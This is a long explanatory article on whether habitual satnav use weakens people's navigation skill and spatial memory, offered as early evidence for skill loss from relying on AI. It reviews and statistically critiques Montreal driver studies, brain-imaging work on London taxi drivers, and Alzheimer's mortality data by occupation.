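# Skill loss from relying on AI: the evidence from satnavs and spatial memory

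## How people find their way, and what a satnav does for them

A satnav is any device or app that finds its user's position by satellite and gives directions to a destination. Research papers usually call it GPS, after the American satellite system. Satnavs have been in ordinary cars and pockets for about twenty years, and most now give directions one turn at a time, so the user need not plan the route. Planning is part of wayfinding, the psychological term for choosing and following a route to a destination. In *Wayfinding as a Social Activity*, Dalton, Hölscher and Montello (2019) distinguish wayfinding from locomotion, which means moving safely through one's immediate surroundings.

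Satnavs have done part of people's thinking for two decades, so people who study AI look to their users for early evidence on whether relying on a machine weakens the skill it replaces. AI assistants now help with medicine, programming and study, but few people have relied on one for more than a few years, whereas some drivers have followed a satnav for most of their adult lives. Wayfinding is also convenient to study, because researchers can take the device away, put someone in a street or a virtual maze, and count the wrong turns. The comparison is limited, since a satnav does one narrow job and its user soon finds out whether it has worked.

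### What a person learns about a place

Anyone who moves through a place picks up some knowledge of its landmarks, routes and layout, called environmental knowledge. In 1975 the psychologists Siegel and White divided it into three kinds, and researchers still use their terms. Landmark knowledge is knowing what distinctive things along the way look like. Route knowledge is knowing the sequence of choices at junctions. A person may store that sequence as a list of directions (left, straight on, right) or as pairings of a landmark and a direction, such as "turn left at the gas station", an example from *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task* (Kim and Bock, 2021). Survey knowledge is knowing the whole layout, including the distance and direction between places the person has never travelled between.

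Siegel and White thought that people acquire the three in that order. Burte and Montello (2017), in *How sense-of-direction and learning intentionality relate to spatial knowledge acquisition*, compared this with Montello's rival account, in which people pick up some sense of distance and direction from their first visit. Recent evidence favours Montello. Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge*, had 45 people walk a route of about 700 metres in Zurich three times within a week, using a tablet map that showed the route and their position. After each walk, the participants picked out photographs of buildings they had passed (landmark knowledge), recalled which way they had gone at each one (route knowledge), and drew arrows from the starting point towards the buildings (survey knowledge). They did better than chance on all three after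 a single walk. They recalled 54% of the turns, compared with 33% for guessing, and their arrows were off by an average of 51 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. All three scores had improved by the second visit. The researchers had told the participants they would be tested on the buildings, so they probably looked around more than most people navigating by phone.

Survey knowledge is close to what most people mean by a mental map. Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, made the term "cognitive map" famous in his 1948 paper *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Historians still argue over what he meant by it, and Delmore (2025) contends in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that later psychologists have badly misread the paper. In everyday scientific use, a cognitive map is a mental representation of where places are relative to one another, which allows shortcuts and detours. Some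 definitions are stricter. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a 2024 review, most investigators reserve the word "map" for a representation that puts many locations on a single coordinate system.

Few people seem to have a map that good. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let 32 people explore a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then told them to walk from one object to another by the shortest path, sometimes with a barrier in the way. When people got round a barrier successfully, 90% of their paths were ones they hadn't walked while exploring, so they had learned more than a set of routes. Yet in an earlier experiment in the same maze, when people had to head straight for an unseen object, they missed its direction by around 70 degrees, where guessing would give 90. Chrastil and Warren conclude that people mostly learn something like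 a rough network of places and the paths that join them, with approximate distances and angles. That is enough to find a detour when a road closes, and the rest of the evidence makes more sense if "cognitive map" has this looser meaning.

### Two strategies and two brain regions

Two people can follow the same familiar route without error while using different mental strategies. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two. People using the spatial memory strategy find their way by the relations among landmarks and build a cognitive map in the process. This strategy depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people also need to remember events. People using the stimulus-response strategy learn which turns to make at known points. This depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits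 such as riding a bicycle. Damage to the hippocampal circuit impairs spatial memory but not stimulus-response learning, and damage to the caudate circuit has the opposite effect. The stimulus-response strategy is rigid, but it lets people travel a daily route on autopilot.

Both strategies work on a familiar route, so a researcher has to change something to tell them apart. Dahmani and Bohbot used a virtual maze with twelve paths leading from a centre, surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids and mountains. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which of each pair led to a hidden object. Someone might learn "the path a bit to the right of the pyramids" or "when I see the pyramids, go left", and score perfectly either way. Then the experimenters paired the paths differently, so that a path once on the left of its pair was now on the right. Someone who had learned the path's position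 relative to the pyramids still found the object, but someone who had learned to go left chose the wrong path.

Many people rely on learned turns even without a satnav. Bohbot, McKenzie and colleagues (2012), in *Virtual navigation strategies from childhood to senescence*, tested 599 people on a similar maze and recorded which strategy each began with. Among eight-year-olds, 84% began with the spatial strategy, against 46% of young adults and 39% of older adults. The children's maze was simpler and had extra landmarks, which may have encouraged the spatial strategy, so the size of the drop after childhood is uncertain. Still, more than half the adults began by memorising turns, so a satnav user who does the same is not showing damage. A 2013 paper, *Caudate nucleus-dependent navigational strategies are associated with increased use of addictive drugs*, lists evidence that the brain systems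 behind the two strategies sometimes cooperate, sometimes work independently and sometimes compete.

Dahmani and Bohbot liken following a satnav to the stimulus-response strategy, since "turn right at the next intersection" ties an action to a point on the road. The comparison only partly holds, because someone who has learned to turn left at the bakery had to notice the bakery and remember to turn there, whereas a satnav user is told where to turn every time and doesn't need to remember anything.

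### One walk, with and without guidance

Suppose a woman steps off a train in a town she has visited a few times and wants to walk to a friend's house across the river.

| Step | Unaided | With turn-by-turn guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Locate herself | She recognises the clock over the main exit and remembers that the river is behind the station. | The satnav computes her position and marks it with a dot. |
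| Plan | She recalls that the house is near a church beyond the bridge, and picks streets as far as the bridge. | She types the address and the satnav computes the whole route. |
| Choose at junctions | At each corner she takes the street that keeps her heading for the bridge. | An instruction gives the turn, and she matches it to a street. |
| Update her position | She keeps rough track of how far she has come and which way she is facing. | The dot moves. |
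| Notice errors | She expects a school on the left, finds a car park, stops and thinks again. | The satnav detects that she has left the route and computes another. |

The unaided column is close to what twenty London taxi drivers described in Spiers and Maguire (2008), *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*. The drivers took imaginary passengers around a detailed video-game copy of central London. Straight afterwards, they watched a recording of their driving and described what they had been thinking as they drove. Spiers and Maguire sorted 12,484 of these thoughts into categories. Where they had good eye-tracking data, it confirmed 94% of the drivers' reports of having looked at something.

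Planning came in stages. A driver first recalled where the destination was, then settled its direction, then chose streets, and often chose only the first few and filled in the rest on the way. Between decisions the drivers looked out for a particular street or landmark to confirm that they were on course. Only one kind of thought came before route planning more often than chance would predict, and that was the discovery that something expected was not there. For much of the time they were "coasting", with no directed thought at all. So unaided wayfinding is far from constant effort. The work comes in short bursts, and turn-by-turn guidance removes most of them. (These drivers had worked in London for eighteen years on average, so a visitor would presumably coast less.)

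Verbal reports include only what people notice themselves thinking, and people keep track of their position partly without noticing. *Wayfinding in Interior Environments*, a 2020 review, divides this tracking into two methods: taking bearings from things in view, and estimating the distance and direction travelled since the last known point. People also use rules of thumb to choose their way at junctions. They tend to prefer routes with fewer decision points, or streets that deviate least from the direction of the goal, according to *Spatial decision dynamics during wayfinding*, a 2018 paper.

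A walker guided by a satnav is left mostly with walking, along with matching each instruction to the street in front of her and judging whether it makes sense. How much she has to do depends on the satnav's design. Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019), in *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, place satnav features on a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine acting with no possibility of intervention. They put a position dot that is always visible at the top level, and a button that shows the dot for ten seconds two levels lower. A paper map shows the streets, but the walker has to work out where she is on it.

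This kind of handover is called cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or other external aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Using a shopping list is another example. The term describes what happens during the task and doesn't imply any later effect on the person, good or bad.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People make three different claims about what happens after someone has used a satnav, and often treat them as one. The mildest is that a guided person learns less about the particular place, so that a woman guided from the station to a house, for example, could not find her way back. To test this, researchers can randomly assign people to travel the same route with different amounts of help, then find out what they know about it. Brügger and colleagues did so with 64 people on an 800-metre route in Zurich, using four versions of a satnav that left the walker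 more or less to do. Nobody made a mistake while following the route with the satnav. When the researchers took it away and told everyone to walk the same route in reverse, 22 of the 64 took at least one wrong turn. The number who went wrong ranged from three out of sixteen with some versions to ten out of sixteen with another.

A person who could not retrace that route might still do well in the next town with the phone switched off. It is therefore a separate claim that habitual users lose their general ability through lack of practice, which is called skill atrophy. Showing skill atrophy requires a test in a place that is new to everyone, so that the score reflects ability and not local knowledge. It also requires measuring the same people before and after a long period of use, ideally with satnav use assigned at random. Dahmani and Bohbot came nearer to this than a single comparison could.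 They tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and managed to retest 13 of them three years later.

If heavy satnav users navigate worse than light users in a single comparison, the cause may be selection, meaning that weaker navigators choose to use satnavs more. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking drivers to rate their own sense of direction, and found no link between those ratings and lifetime hours of satnav use. However, this research measures sense of direction only by self-rating on a questionnaire, and poor navigators may not know that they are poor.

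The third claim concerns a skill never formed. A child who follows a satnav during the years when others learn to find their way may never learn to do so. A before-and-after study of adults cannot detect this, because they had no earlier skill to lose. Researchers would have to follow children as they grow up, or compare young adults who grew up with guidance with otherwise similar people who did not. Little of the existing research can help. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies of satnav use and navigation, but included only people aged sixteen and over.

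Both claims about ability depend on an unaided test, which measures performance after the tool has been removed. With the satnav running, good and poor navigators arrive at about the same time, because arrival time reflects both the person and the device. Good aided performance is therefore no evidence that the ability survives. A bad unaided score doesn't necessarily show that the ability is lost, though, since someone who has followed guidance for years may be out of the habit of looking around and recover after an afternoon's practice.

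Researchers and commentators read the evidence in four main ways. One view, held by Dahmani and Bohbot, is that regular satnav use erodes people's general ability to navigate. A narrower view is that people who follow a satnav keep that ability but learn less about the places they travel through. A third is that weaker navigators choose satnavs, and that the device did not cause their weakness. The fourth is that the skill shifts to the person and the tool together. Edwin Hutchins, whose work Dalton and colleagues describe, similarly found that sailors and instruments jointly produced navigation on US Navy ships. People who hold this view will suspect that testing someone without the satnav measures the wrong thing.

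## The view that regular satnav use weakens navigation ability

Véronique Bohbot, a neuroscientist at McGill University in Montreal, warned about satnavs several years before she and Louisa Dahmani published their study of drivers. She argued in McGill University's *GPS puts our brains on autopilot* (2016) that people who follow directions have little reason to call up a mental map, so the hippocampus may be underused for decades. Datta (2026), in the magazine essay *Whatever happened to getting lost?*, gives the study of drivers as the first piece of evidence that the end of getting lost has "cost us something".

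Dahmani and Bohbot started from earlier experiments in which people who travelled a route with a satnav learned less about it than people who used a map or no aid. They go further and argue that the weakness carries over to places where the person has never used a satnav, because people who habitually follow instructions become less inclined to take in their surroundings and less able to build a cognitive map from them. They propose two possible causes. One is disuse, in which drivers who don't need to look for landmarks stop looking. The other is competition between the hippocampal system and the system for stimulus-response learning. Damage to the hippocampal circuit can improve stimulus-response learning, so constantly using the stimulus-response system might hold back the hippocampal one. This second idea is more speculative, since they did not scan the drivers' brains.

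They also give an example of how losing this ability could be dangerous. Inuit travellers traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and the sky. In parts of northern Canada, the direct line that a satnav computes is rarely the best route, because it doesn't account for hazards. Someone there who has come to depend on the device could die if it breaks.

### Fifty drivers and two mazes

To test the idea, Dahmani and Bohbot recruited 60 healthy adults aged 19 to 35, asking for people who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They excluded ten, including six who turned out not to be regular drivers and one whose lifetime satnav use was far above everyone else's. Most of the remaining 32 men and 18 women used a satnav at least once a week.

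An interviewer asked each driver how much they used a satnav in a typical week, how long they had used one and whether the amount had changed, then estimated their lifetime use in hours. The drivers also filled in two questionnaires. One measured reliance, or how often they used a satnav in situations such as taking a new route to a place they had already visited. The other measured their sense of dependence, with statements such as "I feel anxious when driving without a GPS".

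All but one of the drivers tried the virtual maze with twelve paths described earlier, in which the experimenters change how the paths are paired to identify people who have only learned to go left. The drivers practised until they had chosen correctly 11 times out of 12 over two rounds. They then took two test rounds, called probes, with four choices in each. The first probe measures how much a person relied on the spatial memory strategy. The second also measures whether the person learns from mistakes in the first. On average, people scored 0.73 points higher on the second probe. Dahmani and Bohbot treat a failure to improve as a sign of the rigidity that comes with relying on learned turns.

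The second maze had eight paths and a landscape of mountains, trees and boulders. Barriers closed four of the paths while the player collected objects from the other four. The barriers were then removed, and the player had to find the remaining objects without going back to a path already visited. A player could use a spatial strategy, such as remembering that the objects lay between the boulder and the tree, or memorise a sequence, such as taking the path straight ahead and then skipping one on the right. Once the player had completed a round without error, the experimenters ran a probe in which a wall hid the landscape. In this probe, unlike those in the first maze, people who used the spatial strategy should make more errors, because they have lost their landmarks, while people who memorised a sequence should be little affected.

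Afterwards the players drew a map of the maze, earning one point for each landmark they included and another for placing it correctly. They also explained how they had solved the task. Raters scored each explanation from 0 (a sequence of turns with no landmarks) to 3 (a spatial strategy using several landmarks) and agreed 98% of the time.

### What separated heavy users from light users

Drivers with more lifetime hours of satnav use did slightly worse on several measures. The correlation was −0.22 with the first probe in the twelve-path maze, −0.22 with the quality of the map, −0.20 with the strategy score, −0.21 with the number of landmarks they used and −0.26 with the number they noticed. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which here is between 4% and 7%.

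These results are small, but they fit together, because someone who notices fewer landmarks has less to build a map from and will draw a poorer one. Dahmani and Bohbot also looked separately at the 17 people who had begun the second maze with the spatial strategy, to see whether heavy satnav use was associated with using that strategy badly as well as less often. The heavier users among them noticed fewer landmarks (−0.37). Their other scores also differed in the expected direction, but none of those differences was significant.

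Other results fit the theory less well. Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as light users did. If heavy users depended more on memorised turns, they should have made fewer errors than light users when the wall hid the landscape in the second maze. But lifetime use was almost unrelated to the number of errors in that maze (0.04).

The statistical tests are also more lenient than they look. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 33 correlations between satnav use and maze performance and counted nine as significant because their 95% intervals excluded zero. But they used one-tailed intervals, which exclude zero more easily, because they had predicted the direction of the effect. In a conventional two-tailed test with fifty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the 33 is that large, the −0.33 between sense of dependence and the second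 probe, and one or two would be expected by chance alone. The dependence questionnaire is also a poor measure of use. Drivers score higher if they agree that they easily get lost in unfamiliar places without a satnav, so the score partly measures how poorly they think they navigate.

They say their bootstrap method, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the same people, corrects for making so many comparisons. Some resampling methods do correct for this by simulating all the tests together, but calculating an interval for each correlation separately does not.

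None of this rules out the effect. If the true correlation were 0.2, a two-tailed test on fifty people would detect it only about 28% of the time, so a small real effect would tend to produce a string of weak results pointing the same way. But the agreement among the results is weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from the same fifty people and several overlap. For example, someone who noticed few landmarks in the second maze was bound to use few of them and to draw a sparse map.

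### Thirteen drivers, three years later

A comparison made at one point in time cannot show that anyone got worse, so the follow-up matters more. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up, but about three years after the first session they invited all fifty drivers back. Most had been students, and many had left the city or could not be reached. Thirteen returned, nine men and four women. Their first-session scores had been similar to those of the drivers who did not return.

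Dahmani and Bohbot subtracted each person's first score from the second, then checked whether people who had used a satnav for more hours in between had got worse, after adjusting for the first score and for satnav use before the study. The correlation was −0.68 (interval −0.91 to −0.10) for the second probe in the twelve-path maze and −0.52 (interval −0.79 to −0.21) for map drawing. People whose reliance scores had risen most also tended to draw worse maps, notice fewer landmarks and take longer to learn the first maze. Altogether, seven of 22 correlations were significant by the same one-tailed standard.

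This is the best evidence for the view. The analysis adjusts for each person's first score, so heavy satnav users having been worse at mazes from the start would not by itself produce the result. Ageing is also an unlikely explanation, because the drivers were young and their scores on general tests of memory and reasoning had not changed. Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that satnav use probably causes the decline, but they warn against strong conclusions because correlations can arise by chance in such a small group.

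The table shows the correlations with hours of use from the first session and the follow-up. A dagger marks those that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant.

| Measure | Lifetime hours, 50 drivers | Hours since first session, 13 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| First probe, twelve-path maze | −0.22 † | 0.05 |
| Second probe, twelve-path maze | −0.08 | −0.68 † |
| Map drawing | −0.22 † | −0.52 † |
| Strategy score | −0.20 † | −0.27 |
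| Landmarks used | −0.21 † | −0.32 † |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 † | −0.57 |

The results for map drawing and landmark use were consistent across the two sessions, but the probe results were not. In the first session, heavy satnav users did worse than others on the first probe and about as well on the second. In the follow-up, heavy use was associated with a decline on the second probe and no change on the first. If three years of satnav use had weakened the spatial memory strategy, heavy users' scores should have fallen on the first probe, since that was where they had initially done worse. Each probe is also scored out of only four, so the correlation could change considerably if two or three people gained or lost a point.

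### How much thirteen people can show

A test has 80% power for a correlation of a certain size if it would detect a true correlation of that size four times out of five. To work out what thirteen people can detect, statisticians convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the uncertainty is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. For 80% power in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, z has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the uncertainty. With thirteen people:

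z = 2.80 / √(13 − 3) = 2.80 / 3.16 = 0.89

Converting back gives r = 0.71. Adjusting for two other variables, as Dahmani and Bohbot did, reduces the 10 under the square root to 8 and raises the result to 0.76. A one-tailed test with the same adjustment lowers it to 0.71. In each case, the follow-up could reliably detect only correlations of 0.7 or more.

Another group, Topete, He and colleagues (2024), calculated in *How is GPS used?* that they needed 191 people to detect a correlation of 0.20 and 59 to detect one of 0.35. The formula gives similar numbers, 194 and 62. The correlations among the fifty Montreal drivers were mostly close to 0.20. If the true effect is about that size, a follow-up of thirteen people would detect it roughly one time in ten.

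Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With thirteen people and adjustment for two other variables, a correlation must reach about 0.60 to pass a conventional two-tailed test, so a true correlation of 0.2 could pass only if chance tripled it. Dahmani and Bohbot describe their follow-up effects as moderate to large and count this in their favour, but any significant estimate from a study this small was likely to be large. The jump from −0.2 to −0.68 may instead have occurred because tracking changes within each person removes stable differences between people that blur a single comparison. The sample is too small to tell which explanation is right.

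Some of the published intervals are also suspiciously narrow. For the correlation of −0.64 between increased reliance and worse map drawing, Dahmani and Bohbot give an interval from −0.83 to −0.50, but the formula above gives −0.90 to −0.07. For the −0.52 between hours of use and map drawing, the formula gives −0.85 to 0.12, which includes zero. The two methods roughly agree for the −0.68, and for the −0.67 between increased reliance and noticing fewer landmarks. Bootstrap intervals are often too narrow in small groups because the method resamples only the people in the group. By the conventional standard, four of the 22 correlations would be significant, not seven. Chance would produce only one on average, but all 22 come from the same thirteen people, so one or two unusual drivers could account for several of them.

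The study has other problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. All thirteen drivers used a satnav during the three years, so there was no comparison group without one. The correlations also don't show that anybody got worse. They would look the same if heavy users had not changed while light users improved, perhaps by remembering the mazes. Dahmani and Bohbot call the relationship dose-dependent, on the grounds that people who used satnavs more declined more, but this only restates the correlation. Anything else that rose along with satnav use and lowered scores could produce the same pattern. For example, a driver whose life had become busier might both use a satnav more and try less hard in the laboratory.

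### Whether the satnav use came first

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that satnav use came before weak navigation, rather than weak navigators simply choosing satnavs. Their evidence is drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction, which were unrelated to lifetime hours of satnav use (0.07) or to reliance on satnavs (−0.01). In the follow-up, changes in these ratings were not significantly related to how much people had used a satnav since the first session.

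The inference works only if people know how good their spatial memory is, and the same drivers' maze scores suggest that they don't. Self-ratings were unrelated to any measure in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but then did worse on the second probe (−0.28). Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that such people may be falsely confident about what they have learned. If so, self-ratings cannot show that heavy satnav users started out with spatial memory as good as anyone else's. A driver with poor spatial memory might come to rely on a satnav because it makes journeys easier, without ever concluding that their sense of direction was poor.

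The follow-up version of the argument is weaker still. The correlation between satnav hours and change in self-rated sense of direction was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98. That interval includes almost every possible correlation, so the result is hardly evidence that the two are unrelated. A more direct check would be whether people who did badly in the mazes at the first session went on to use satnavs more over the next three years, but the published correlations don't settle this.

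The Montreal study is also unusual in finding no link between satnav use and self-rated sense of direction. Topete and colleagues surveyed 249 people, mostly students, and found that those who used turn-by-turn guidance more rated their sense of direction distinctly lower (−0.46). Miola and colleagues also found a negative relationship when they pooled the results of many studies. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older drivers who used a satnav more rated their sense of direction lower but navigated no worse in tests, the opposite of the Montreal result.

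The way Dahmani and Bohbot measured use may be part of the reason. A lifetime total in hours doesn't distinguish drivers who follow every instruction from those who keep the satnav running to watch for traffic jams. Topete and colleagues found that people used satnavs most often for time and traffic estimates, and that this kind of use was not significantly related to sense of direction. Combining the two kinds of use would tend to hide any greater dependence on instructions among poor navigators. It could also hide some of the harm, if following instructions is what causes it.

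### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-year follow-up. Miola and colleagues searched for studies in December 2022 and would have accepted ones that followed people over time, but they classed all 23 they included as either experiments or single comparisons. Topete and colleagues called the Montreal result promising but noted that it was based on thirteen people, and they proposed a new study that would track people's satnav use over a long period.

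Researchers have run more single comparisons, with conflicting results. Topete and colleagues guided 61 people around a virtual campus on a screen in a laboratory, then asked them to point towards eight buildings and place them on a blank map. People who felt more dependent on satnavs did worse (a correlation of −0.34). Those who reported more turn-by-turn use also did somewhat worse (−0.23), but this difference was not significant. The correlation for turn-by-turn use is almost identical to those from Montreal, and detecting it reliably would have taken about 146 people. Topete and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether satnavs weaken navigation or weak navigators depend on satnavs.

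A 2019 study by Ishikawa supports Dahmani and Bohbot more directly. People who had used in-car satnavs more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered the shape of routes less well, even after Ishikawa took their self-rated sense of direction and spatial aptitude into account. However, the navigation test had only three trials, which makes the scores unreliable.

A study of mostly young Americans suggests otherwise. PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* quotes one of the study's researchers, Yavuz, as finding "no effect at all" of satnav use on navigation skill, at least for people finding their way through new places with a map. Both results could be right, because the Montreal mazes had no map, and a person who has stopped noticing landmarks might still read a map well.

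Few researchers have tested whether young people who grew up with satnavs never learned to navigate. He, Protzko and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages and reported results "consistent with the concern" that satnavs hold back younger adults. They asked people about their satnav use, sense of direction and anxiety about finding their way, but did not test anyone's navigation. A survey like this cannot separate the effects of growing up with satnavs from those of being young.

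Bohbot has continued to defend the view. In *Find your way*, a 2022 Toronto Star article by Sismondo, she said that people who used a satnav for every trip differed from those who used one once a month or never. The 2020 paper does not compare these groups; it reports correlations with hours of use and with questionnaire scores. Sismondo adds that the link is only a correlation. Dahmani and Bohbot do not seem to have published a larger follow-up. To detect a true correlation of 0.2 between satnav use and decline, such a study would need about 190 people to return for the second session. If only one in four returned, as in Montreal, the researchers would have to recruit about 750.

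## Evidence from the brain: the hippocampus, taxi drivers and dementia

Dahmani and Bohbot's idea that satnavs leave the hippocampus underused depends on other people's brain research. News reports have gone further, suggesting that satnavs switch off parts of the brain and that navigating without them may help prevent Alzheimer's disease. These claims are based mainly on one experiment with filmed routes, a series of studies of London taxi drivers and an analysis of American death certificates.

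### Ten films of Soho

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, studied what happens in the brain when people stop choosing their own route. They recruited 24 people aged 20 to 35 who barely knew Soho, a district of central London with a dense network of streets. The participants studied its layout and street names for a week, and then the experimenters tested them during a two-hour walk around it. The next day, the participants lay in a scanner and watched ten films of about four and a half minutes each, which followed new routes through Soho at walking pace.

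In five of the films they had to navigate. The screen showed a destination, and before each junction they pressed a button to say which way was shortest. They were right 80% of the time. The film then continued along a route fixed in advance, which sometimes took the wrong street and forced a detour. In the other five films the experimenters asked them not to navigate, and the screen showed which button to press.

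The study used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of how active each part of the brain is. When people were navigating and entered a new street, activity in the rear part of the right hippocampus rose if the street had more connecting streets than the last one and fell if it had fewer. This happened just as they entered, but not while they moved along the street or chose a direction. They were probably recalling the connections rather than seeing them, because newcomers to Soho who watched the same films could not tell whether the number had gone up or down. At detours, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose with the number of streets available just beyond the next junction. That result used a more lenient statistical threshold than the main hippocampal one.

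Neither pattern appeared when people followed instructions. In the hippocampus, the difference between the two kinds of film was clearly significant when compared directly. This comparison matters because a pattern can miss significance in one condition by chance.

University College London said in a press release, which PsyPost carried in 2017, that using a satnav "switches off" parts of the brain. Nobody in the experiment used a satnav, and activity in the hippocampus stopped varying with the number of connecting streets but did not necessarily fall. Hugo Spiers, the senior researcher, was more exact in the same release, saying that these regions "simply don't respond to the street network". Unlike many satnav users, the participants had also memorised the area beforehand. A driver following directions through an unfamiliar town has no street network to recall, with or without a satnav.

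Lower hippocampal activity during a task is also different from shrinkage. The same 24 people watched both kinds of film in one session, and their hippocampi responded to the streets in only one kind, so the effect of the instructions wore off within minutes. Taking the lift uses the leg muscles less than climbing the stairs, but whether the muscles waste away depends on how much the person walks the rest of the time, over months and years. The hippocampus is also used for other things, such as remembering events, which a driver continues to do while following a satnav. To show shrinkage, researchers would need to measure the volume of the same people's hippocampi with structural scans taken years apart.

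### Learning the streets of London

The best structural brain scans of navigators come from London, where taxi drivers have to pass a hard set of exams. They must learn "the Knowledge", which covers about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest. This usually takes three to four years.

Maguire, Gadian and colleagues (2000), in *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers*, compared licensed taxi drivers with people who did not drive taxis. The drivers had larger posterior (rear) hippocampi and smaller anterior (front) ones. The study included only sixteen drivers, all men, with an average of 14.3 years' experience, and their hippocampi were no larger overall than those of the other group, according to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning* (2012). The pattern was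 stronger in drivers with more experience, which suggested that the work had caused it. But the study compared people at only one point in time, so it could not rule out that people with large posterior hippocampi make better taxi drivers and stay in the job longer.

Driving itself, or the stress of London traffic, could also have explained the difference. *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (Maguire, Woollett and Spiers, 2006) compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who had similar driving experience and stress but followed fixed routes. There were 18 taxi drivers and 17 bus drivers, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2019), a teaching summary. The taxi drivers again had more tissue towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front, and volume varied with years of experience only in the taxi drivers.

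Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, followed the same people over time, which the earlier studies could not do. They scanned 79 men at the start of their taxi training and 31 men who were not training, and tested everyone's memory. Three to four years later they repeated the scans and tests. The trainees who returned were 39 who had qualified and 20 who had failed or given up.

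At the start, the three groups were indistinguishable in intelligence, memory and hippocampal volume. By the end, the posterior hippocampus had grown on both sides in the men who qualified, with no significant change in the men who failed or those who never trained. This is strong evidence that learning can change the size of the adult hippocampus. However, the trainees weren't randomly assigned to pass or fail, and Woollett and Maguire suggest that those who qualified may have had a genetic predisposition to this kind of growth. They also tested each group's growth separately. The group that failed was half the size of the group that qualified, so any growth in it was less likely to be statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups may be smaller than it looks.

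The growth seems to come with a loss in other kinds of memory. The qualified men became better than the untrained men at judging distances between London landmarks, but worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. In an earlier paper, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), Woollett and Maguire had found that working taxi drivers were also worse than other people at learning pairs of words. So a bigger posterior hippocampus does not mean a better memory in general.

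London taxi drivers seem to carry some of their skill to other places. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, male taxi drivers learning an unfamiliar town followed routes better than other men and drew better maps. They did less well with a new area that they had to fit into the London they already knew. If practice in one city builds an ability that works in another, lack of practice might weaken that ability. However, these drivers may have been good at learning towns before they took up the job.

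### From gains to losses

None of the London studies measured what happens to people who stop finding their own way because a satnav does it for them. The nearest evidence comes from retired taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire report that earlier work found the opposite pattern to working drivers, both in the hippocampus and on memory tests, and they take this as a hint that the changes reverse when drivers stop using what they learned. The hint is tentative, partly because retired men are older than working ones and the hippocampus shrinks with age anyway. Even if the reversal is real, Woollett and Maguire describe it as "normalized", which suggests that the drivers lost only what they had gained. Satnav users never had those gains, so the question for them is whether someone with an ordinary hippocampus can end up below the ordinary level.

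The men who failed to qualify had trained for an average of 36 months at about 17 hours a week, or roughly 2,600 hours if they kept it up throughout. That much deliberate study of a very complicated city produced no growth that the scans could detect. The men who qualified put in about 35 hours a week, or some 5,800 hours. A driver who leaves half an hour of wayfinding a day to a satnav for ten years gives up about 1,800 hours of practice, most of which would have been on familiar roads. Losses need not mirror gains, but these figures make it hard to believe that ordinary satnav use would shrink the hippocampus enough to show on a scan.

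But they don't show that satnav use is harmless. The men who failed were still better than untrained men at judging distances between London landmarks, so they had learned a good deal about the city without any visible change in their brains. People could presumably also lose knowledge or skill without any change showing on a scan.

### Alzheimer's disease among taxi and ambulance drivers

Alzheimer's disease damages the hippocampus early, so researchers have asked whether people who navigate for a living are less likely to get it. Patel, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers*, examined nearly nine million American death certificates from 2020 to 2022, which recorded the job each person did for most of their working life. They calculated the share of deaths due to Alzheimer's in 443 occupations, adjusting for age at death, sex, race,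 ethnic group and education. Ambulance drivers and taxi drivers had the two lowest shares.

| Occupation | Deaths | Deaths from Alzheimer's | Adjusted share | Average age at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance drivers | 1,348 | 10 | 0.91% | 64.2 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 16,658 | 171 | 1.03% | 67.8 |
| Bus drivers | 43,295 | 1,345 | 1.65% | 74.0 |
| Ship captains | 4,199 | 117 | 2.12% | 72.6 |
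| Aircraft pilots | 8,465 | 387 | 2.34% | 78.1 |

The adjusted share for the whole population was 1.69%. Before looking at the data, Patel and colleagues expected taxi and ambulance drivers to do well. They chose the other three jobs in the table for comparison because people in them mostly travel predetermined routes. The contrast between taxi and bus drivers fits the London scans. The result for ambulance drivers is based on only ten deaths, so most of the evidence comes from the taxi drivers.

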